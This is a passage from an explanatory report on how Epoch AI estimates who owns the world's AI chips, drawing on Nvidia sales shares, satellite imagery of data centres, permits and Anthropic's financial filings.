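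| Share of data-centre revenue, 2025 | 21% | about 13% | about 9% | about 9% | 7–8% | Capex for Meta and Oracle, mainly Nvidia's statements for Amazon and Google |

The 2024 shares did not fit Nvidia's statements for 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, and Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four cloud companies would have been at least 5 points short of the required 50%. Nvidia's statements did not show which companies filled this gap, but Oracle's accounts provided some evidence. Its capex of about $35 billion was half of Meta's, and nearly all of it went on equipment because Oracle leases its buildings. Epoch AI put Oracle at 7–8% and raised Amazon and Google to help fill the rest of the gap. Press reports that Amazon and Google had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell servers made a large fall in their shares unlikely but did not establish exact figures.

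Epoch AI raised Meta's assumed share of Nvidia's revenue from 11% to 13–14% for 2025 after comparing the implied spending with Meta's total capex. At a constant 11%, the proportion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which seemed implausible while AI was driving up the company's spending. At 13–14%, the proportion rose slightly. This is weak evidence, because Meta does not disclose how much it spends on AI chips and the adjustment is small relative to its capex. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so two percentage points are worth $4 billion, or about 6% of Meta's $72 billion capex. Epoch AI also tried to calculate Nvidia purchases directly from capex, which gave 11% for Meta.

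For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch AI took Nvidia's "slightly over 50%" to mean 53% and lowered all five shares until they added up to that. Nvidia's statement was the only constraint at this step. Nvidia did not say which companies' shares had fallen, so the estimates for that quarter cannot show whether Microsoft or Meta, for example, had cut back.

A final adjustment converts shares of revenue into shares of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, they get (1 − hd) / (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With h at 50%, this factor is between 1.03 and 1.06.

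The intervals for two owners' chip counts can overlap even when it is clear which owns more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that part of each interval comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. If the true total is higher than estimated, both owners have more chips than estimated, and their order may stay the same.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and until the end of 2025 they sold few or none to outside customers. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUs using Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of the price Google pays its suppliers. In Epoch AI's table, a TPU v6e costs about $4,059 and has 93% of an H100's peak speed. A billion dollars of revenue from these chips therefore represents about 230,000 H100e, against 40,000 for a billion dollars of H100s. An error in TPU revenue changes the world total almost six times as much as the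 same dollar error in H100 revenue. Google's lead over other owners depends on the TPU estimate, because TPUs supply almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's interval for the TPU share is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

Assigning every TPU to Google is no longer accurate. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, one gigawatt would power roughly 600,000 TPUs. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of the year's TPU production if forecasts of total production are right.

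Evidence on Amazon's Trainium chips is thin. Epoch AI's table lists exactly 125,000 Trainium2 chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, with no uncertainty intervals. These entries appear to spread a longer period's total evenly, so they are of little use for measuring quarterly growth. Epoch AI is relatively confident only that Amazon received more than 2 million Trainium2 chips over 2024 and 2025.

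### Other owners and resellers

The five hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity, and xAI owns at least 3%. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and it publishes enough data for a separate estimate. It reported 250,000 chips at the end of 2024 and 850 megawatts of power capacity a year later. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's working chips would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, close to the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

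Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's capacity remains in the category "other", which includes dozens of smaller neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. It also includes what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the US support. These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds. Adding the sovereign AI total to the neocloud total would therefore count many chips twice.

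Resellers create another risk of double counting. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker such as Supermicro, which records revenue when it sells the finished server. Adding the two companies' sales would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI counts each chip once, at the chipmaker, and then assigns it to a final owner. The assignment depends on Nvidia's estimates of where its indirect sales end up. For example, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan came from end customers in the US and Europe. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to their owner, regardless of who uses them.

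### Chips in China

Epoch AI's median estimate of official Nvidia sales to mainland China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. Its figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are less reliable because it has no revenue data and combines analysts' estimates with press reports. For each of the first three quarters of 2024, its sales table lists 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, each worth about 0.35 H100e. Epoch AI cautions against taking the intervals "too literally". It also assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced, all of it to Chinese customers. Counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips together, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

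That share excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips worth 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. These chips do not add to the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded their sale. They have to be subtracted from another owner's count, in practice the "other" category, because Epoch AI assumes that chips attributed to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI stayed with them. With a world total of 20 million H100e, reassigning the smuggled chips to China would raise its share to between about 7% and 13%.

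The evidence for smuggling includes indictments, press investigations and trade records. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each, ignoring the cost of the rest of the server, so this route can explain only part of the estimated smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in six months of government records and other documents, so its figures are a minimum. The median in Epoch AI's report on smuggling is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but within their intervals.

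Customs records offer a partial cross-check. Epoch AI combines them with domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure is within the range of 7–13%, although it describes where chips are and not who owns them.

### Retired chips and chips not yet running

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. So far this makes little difference, because most of the world's capacity is new. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 1.6 million H100e from before 2024. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

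The delay between sale and operation, which includes time at the server maker, has a larger effect. Because the stock tripled in 2025, only about 15 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of the year if the delay were one quarter, and under 12 million if it were two. The delay also varies. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave's fell from about three months in early 2025 to five weeks by the end of the year, partly because leaving expensive chips idle would have cost too much.

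The delay also distorts comparisons between owners. Epoch AI counts xAI's chips mostly when a data centre starts operating, but counts the hyperscalers' chips when Nvidia records the sale. xAI therefore looks smaller relative to the hyperscalers than it is.

### Why peak speed misstates capacity for running models

H100e measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but when a chip runs a model, its speed is often limited by how fast it can read from memory. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models speed and cost as depending on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, the network between chips, and delays.

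The H100 and H200 each count as one H100e because the unit measures peak speed and leaves out memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100 and 141 for the H200, which can also read its memory 43% faster. The H200 can therefore serve more users with long conversations.

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (November 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is working as an agent and each request has 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new tokens to process. One Nvidia GB300, a Blackwell chip, is worth eight H200s on this measure, whereas a Blackwell chip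 is worth only about 2.5 by peak speed.

The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while total peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up 50% of the stock by peak speed but about 73% by the index. One H100e of Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much capacity for running agents as one H100e of other chips.

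The index measures the hardware's theoretical performance rather than its performance with real software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s achieved about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth rate is unaffected. If only the B300 and GB300 fall short, halving their contribution, which is 47% of the total, would reduce growth from 4.6-fold to about 3.5-fold. That is still faster than growth in peak speed.

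The interval of 4.2 to 5.1 reflects uncertainty about shipments and the hardware mix, so it does not cover this kind of error. The result also applies only to one workload with very long stored texts, and the chips could rank differently on shorter requests.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects growth on the index to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for running agents as those sold a year earlier, while the total stock grew by a larger factor. Nvidia's next move, from the GB300 to the Rubin-generation VR200, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, whereas the move from the H200 to the GB300 raised it eightfold.

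## Estimating a data centre's compute from images, permits and power

Sales figures give a total for each owner, but not where the chips are or when they start running. To find out, analysts look at the data centres themselves. A large AI data centre needs so much cooling and electricity that much of the equipment that supplies them stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's compute in six steps. It finds a site, confirms from the outdoor equipment that it is an AI data centre, dates the construction, estimates IT power from the cooling units, infers which chips the owner installed, and converts the result to H100 equivalents (H100e).

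### Finding and identifying a site

Most leads come from company announcements, news reports and commercial databases, and some give only a county or a town. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI also found nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

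From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large, flat, pale roof, but three kinds of equipment distinguish it. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plainer boxes in long rows along the building. A substation in the United States is usually a grey slab with transformers and cables on it, but in China it is often inside a building.

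The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a more detailed guide to reading such images. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The exhaust stacks of gas turbines look circular from above. Backup generators have no visible fans, so an analyst can tell them from chillers, which cool the water or refrigerant circulating through the building.

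Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across, which is enough to see land clearing and new buildings. Recognising the equipment requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the small fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Recent images that sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The guide's author is a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the guide and the database are not independent sources.

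### Dating construction

A series of satellite images shows when builders cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling. It is harder to tell when the computers started running. Analysts look for staff cars in place of construction vehicles, water vapour above the cooling towers, and coloured smears around the fans. The smears indicate that the fans are turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between.

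Builders began clearing land for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024. The first of eight buildings was fully operational about 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but a month later Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 became operational in late May, about two months later than images alone would have suggested.

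Forecasts have larger errors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach one gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. That would take seven buildings, but Oracle had delivered only six by 10 September. Epoch AI now expects the last two to start operating on 1 November, based on how long Building 3 took from the same stage of construction.

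Images can also be used to check company announcements. Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that its 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it declared the steel structures complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that on 3 April the builders had not finished the foundations, and that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the April announcement also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

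### From cooling equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat, so the capacity of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE, the value at full capacity, is usually slightly higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

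The team estimated the capacity of a cooling unit by fitting curves to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, all of which are visible from above.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 per fan. A permit document states the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

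144,480 / 3 × 4,396 = 211.7 million watts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the first half of the calculation, the amount of heat that the towers can remove. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power per building, well under half the cooling capacity. Nominal cooling capacity can be far above what the computers draw because data centres often have spare cooling units and a tower's real output depends on how the operator runs it.

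The method has done well in Epoch AI's own checks. In two cases the team obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. In others it had a separate estimate of IT power, for example from a known number of chips, and the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably overstates the accuracy, because the team reduced the largest error by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data. Specifications for cooling products suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction.

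A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval would extend a factor of about 1.5 either way, similar to the intervals for chip sales. Estimates for individual sites can be less certain. For xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

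Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin using its model of evaporative cooling towers, but the units were air-cooled. Evaporative towers remove more heat per fan because evaporating water absorbs a great deal of heat, so the model greatly overestimated how much heat Fairwater's fans remove. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood notes that over 90% of the facility uses dry cooling.

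Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 megawatts of IT power and no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence. At a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 443 megawatts for the whole facility, close to the 450 megawatts that Lockwood gives for the project. The first result, 1.5 gigawatts, was therefore more than three times too high. Epoch AI noticed the error because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but an error of 50% would have been much harder to spot.

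### Checking the estimate against permits and other records

In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute. The application lists the number of generators and their capacity, and often includes the address, the owner and a site plan. Companies often install enough backup generators to power the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity gives a second estimate of facility power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI data centres now have much less backup power than they need at peak.

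Permits describe plans, which can change. Builders at Fairwater had prepared the ground for one design, but by May 2026 they were regrading it for another with nine buildings. A site may also have more equipment than its permits allow. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35.

Substations provide another check. The Memphis utility company had listed the capacity of one Colossus substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a newer substation of about the same size could also supply roughly 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcement of another 150.

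Abilene is unusually well documented. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch chose 147, near the low end, because it judged that figure the most trustworthy and consistent. If the highest estimate were right, the site would have 29% more power.

Later evidence supports the choice. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 megawatts, or 103 each. Dividing 147 megawatts by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power, close to Oracle's figure. The developer, Crusoe, had earlier reported 103 megawatts per building, so both companies were probably quoting the same design figure. Oracle's statement is therefore stronger evidence that the six buildings were ready than that anyone had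 measured their power.

### From power to chips

Once analysts have a figure for IT power, they divide it by the power needed to run one chip:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rated power for the chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead accounts for the remaining computing equipment. Epoch AI uses 1.14 for the IT overhead. Where it cannot calculate the server overhead from Nvidia's data sheets, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined.

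Suppose the Blackwell chips in an Abilene building are rated at 1,200 watts each. With the combined factor of 1.74, each needs 2,088 watts of IT power, so 103 megawatts can run about 49,000 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, the building has about 123,000 H100e, compared with the 127,000 that Epoch AI lists.

The calculation also helps interpret reported chip counts. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. At 100,000 chips, the site would need 209 megawatts, twice what one Abilene building has. Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

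If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, analysts can run the formula in reverse to estimate IT power. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but such disclosures are rare. More often, even the type of chip is unknown. Epoch AI then uses estimates of chip ownership and assumes that the owner installed whatever it had bought about three months earlier. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

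The assumption about which chips are installed can matter more than any error in the power estimate. Epoch AI estimates that every building at Omaha has 79 megawatts of IT power, but that the first, from 2024, has 40,000 H100 equivalents and the third, from 2026, has 111,000. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth building in 2028, a tenfold increase over the first that comes entirely from newer chips.

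The type of chip in a data centre can be very uncertain. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, though the site's estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts (*AI data centers updates*). Epoch AI had replaced most of the Ascend 910C chips in its estimate with a mixture that included 83,600 of Nvidia's much slower H20s.

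The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about power consumption or the number and type of chips. Later work suggests they were too pessimistic about power capacity but largely right about chips.

### Horinger, a site with few documents

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has less documentation than the American sites, so the estimate depends more on images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates each building separately. Two zones of the campus have cooling dense enough for AI, but a third does not, so the estimate excludes it.

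| Building | Evidence of operation | Date | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished structure, colour smears on fans | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | The same, and parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 | Finished structure, colour smears on fans | August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Local government notice of a completion filing, plus three months to install servers | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW |

In March 2026, Building 4 already had cooling towers, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI therefore waited for later images before counting it.

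Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated the four buildings' combined capacity at 286 megawatts, based on their cooling. Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). The estimate falls between the two, so the design capacity is unlikely to be badly wrong.

It is less certain how much of that capacity Huawei uses. Epoch AI multiplies the 286 megawatts by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which gives 216 megawatts. But that occupancy rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone with many operators. If Huawei's racks were full, the site would use about a third more power than Epoch AI estimates.

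Horinger's three buildings in operation by August have 170 megawatts and an estimated 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales to infer what chips they contain, allowing for a delay before installation. It assumes about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with 76% of an H100's speed, and about 8,000 older 910Bs. Horinger therefore has about 480 H100e per megawatt, against about 1,240 at Abilene. An analyst who applied Abilene's ratio to Horinger's power would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

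Official figures are of limited help. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the New Area has 62 data-centre projects at various stages and 146,000 petaflops of installed AI computing capacity, or 1.46 × 10²⁰ operations per second. It does not give the number format. If the total is for 8-bit arithmetic, the whole New Area has less capacity than the 1.60 × 10²⁰ that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's campus alone, so one of the figures must be wrong or out of date. If it is for 16-bit arithmetic, the New Area's 8-bit capacity would be about twice as high, and Huawei would have around 55% of it. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, but it does not confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

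Comparisons between sites go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, based on an estimate of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI has since raised that estimate to 1.475 million, which reduces the 7% to 5.5%.

### What the images miss

Some AI data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this building, and Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

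Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss because they attract less news coverage and some are in ordinary commercial buildings. Together they could hold a significant share of the world's AI compute.

Many countries publish fewer permits than the United States, where practice also varies between local governments. Without permits, analysts know little about a site's future, especially before construction starts. Visiting the site can partly make up for missing permits. SemiAnalysis visited Envision's Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports SemiAnalysis's figure of 120 megawatts for the first phase. Epoch AI lists 118 megawatts, though that may come from the same visit.

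Images cannot show who rents the chips inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of that site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, but images don't show how they divide its chips. For many sites, even the names are guesses. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative", and in October 2026 it changed the chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, from the data-centre company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)".

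Capacity also differs from use. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks consume 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of maintenance and idle time. The technology company Tencent estimated that computing centres in China used less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color. Moving fans indicate that a building is running but not how much work its chips are doing. Thermal images may eventually help. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that measures heat with pixels 3.5 metres across, sharp enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings.

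### How much of the world's compute the database covers

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI compute. It now has 99 sites in several countries, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

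The interval is wide because the percentage is calculated from two uncertain estimates, the compute at the listed sites and the world total from chip sales. These estimates are also partly connected, because Epoch AI uses chip ownership to infer which chips are at a site and uses some sites to estimate who owns the chips. To avoid circular reasoning, it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data.

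If the sites missing from the database had the same compute per watt as the listed ones, the world's AI data centres would have about 34 gigawatts of IT power, with an interval of 20 to 52 gigawatts. The true figure is probably higher, because the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, whose chips do less computation per watt. The missing sites are also more likely to be small, outside the United States or without visible cooling, so adding up the listed sites by owner would probably understate the shares of Amazon and of companies with many small data centres.

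## Tracking spending on AI compute from accounts, filings and leaks

Financial records are some of the best evidence of who uses computing capacity, because the rent for chips in a data centre appears in the accounts of both tenant and landlord. Satellite images don't show who rents the chips. Financial records are useful only if the analyst knows what each sum measures, however, as news reports often describe very different sums as "spending on AI".

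### Six sums that headlines mix

Anthropic's finances illustrate four kinds of figure. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that investors valued the whole company at $965 billion in a mid-2026 funding round. The company raised $65 billion in that round, money it could spend. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that by the autumn Anthropic had made multi-year commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Its compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, mostly for renting chips from cloud companies.

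Capex is what owners spend on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets. The five hyperscalers' capex was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). One training run costs far less; Epoch AI estimates about $500 million for Grok 4.

Reported losses can also be misleading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of only $693 million. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can swap these notes for shares, so the notes gain value when the company does, and accounting rules treat that gain as Anthropic's loss.

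### From a headline contract to an annual figure

In September 2025, Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion for cloud computing through the end of 2031. Spread evenly over a little more than six years, that is about $2.3 billion a year. But CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online in 2026, so this average overstates the early payments.

CoreWeave's accounts put an upper limit on how much of Meta's contract was active at first. CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two customers accounted for 45% and 20% of that, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the two as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, an annual rate of $800 million. That is about a third of the contract's average annual rate and less than 6%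 of its headline value.

Anthropic's commitments are harder to reduce to an annual figure, because even the total depends on what it includes. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gave a total of $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, but Anthropic left the total blank when it published the prospectus on 26 October. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of agreements to an estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs arriving from 2028. MarketWatch calculated a total of up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating that figure as a measure of fixed liabilities. The $895 billion comes from an amended filing a week later. It excludes the later TPUs and more than $20 billion of AMD chips, because those deals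 have no fixed dollar amount.

Some of these commitments are also firmer than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists a contract with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, which Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. But Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity.

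The amount due soon is the most useful figure for estimating compute in the near future. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts it at about $70 billion within 12 months, or 8% of the total. By spreading contracts evenly, Tom's Hardware calculated a much higher figure, an average of $103 billion a year for just five of the deals.

Dates also need checking. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but the other account, in which Anthropic made these agreements after the end of 2025, fits the balance sheet much better. On 31 December, Anthropic had only about $55 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

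### Turning spending into chips

A developer's annual spending covers a year in which its computing capacity may have doubled or tripled. To estimate how many chips it was renting on a given date, an analyst first needs the run rate on that date:

H100e = run rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI used this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which is 2.7 times as much. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate g, the run rate R at the end of 2024 follows from that year's total S:

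R = S × g / (1 − e^(−g))

Here g is ln 2.7, or about 1, which gives a run rate of $4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed that spending grew somewhat faster than this average within 2025, so it was still lower at the turn of the year. Its median run rate is $3.58 billion.

The next input is the price. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper TPU and Trainium chips, but its bill may also have included costs other than chip time. Epoch AI settled on $1.95:

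$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the 2024 total by the same price, without calculating a run rate, would have given only about 146,000.

An outdated price can cause a larger error. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI's median price for Meta's rentals at the end of 2025 was $1.34. Anthropic's run rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for 3.4 million H100e at $1.34 an hour, but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of its fleet is probably cheaper than the SpaceX deal. However, it also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices after demand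 exceeded its supply.

### Testing the leaks against Anthropic's filing

Before the prospectus, outsiders knew Anthropic's spending mainly from press reports based on leaks. The filing made it possible to measure their errors.

| Quantity | Figure before the filing | Filed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About a third of 2025's, or $2.4 billion | Within rounding |
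| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Compute, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion (planned) | $5.6 billion | 7% too high |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion | Nearly $4.6 billion | 2% too low |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The errors in the compute figures for 2024 and 2025 were well within Epoch AI's margin of plus or minus 20%. The leaked numbers presumably came from the company's own records or plans, so we can't use this result to judge the accuracy of estimates that outsiders build from other evidence.

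The largest error came from combining leaked numbers. Epoch AI added the reported revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion to estimate total expenses, then subtracted compute and attributed the remaining $2.9 billion to staff and other costs. The projected loss was "optimistic", and it was for EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The filed figures show an operating loss of more than $8 billion and leave $5.3 billion for everything except compute. Epoch AI's remainder was therefore too low by almost half, even though its compute figure was nearly right.

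A leak about one supplier can be accurate and still understate total spending. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes the writer Ed Zitron's report that Anthropic paid Amazon Web Services $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The amended filing gives compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 as $14.4 billion (329%) higher than a year earlier. The 2025 total was therefore about $4.4 billion (14.4 / 3.29), and the reported payments to Amazon were about 61% of it.

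The same arithmetic confirms the figure for the latest quarter. Adding $14.4 billion to $4.4 billion gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, and subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter, which matches Epoch AI's "nearly $10 billion". Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

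The filing also helps check the run rate at the end of 2024. Anthropic's compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier, so it spent about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025. It spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $0.93 billion for the first quarter, or $3.7 billion a year. Spending therefore grew by about half from the first quarter to the second. If it was growing at the same pace around the turn of the year, the run rate then was just over $3 billion, and the formula gives about 178,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median was 17% higher, mainly because spending within 2025 grew faster than it had assumed.

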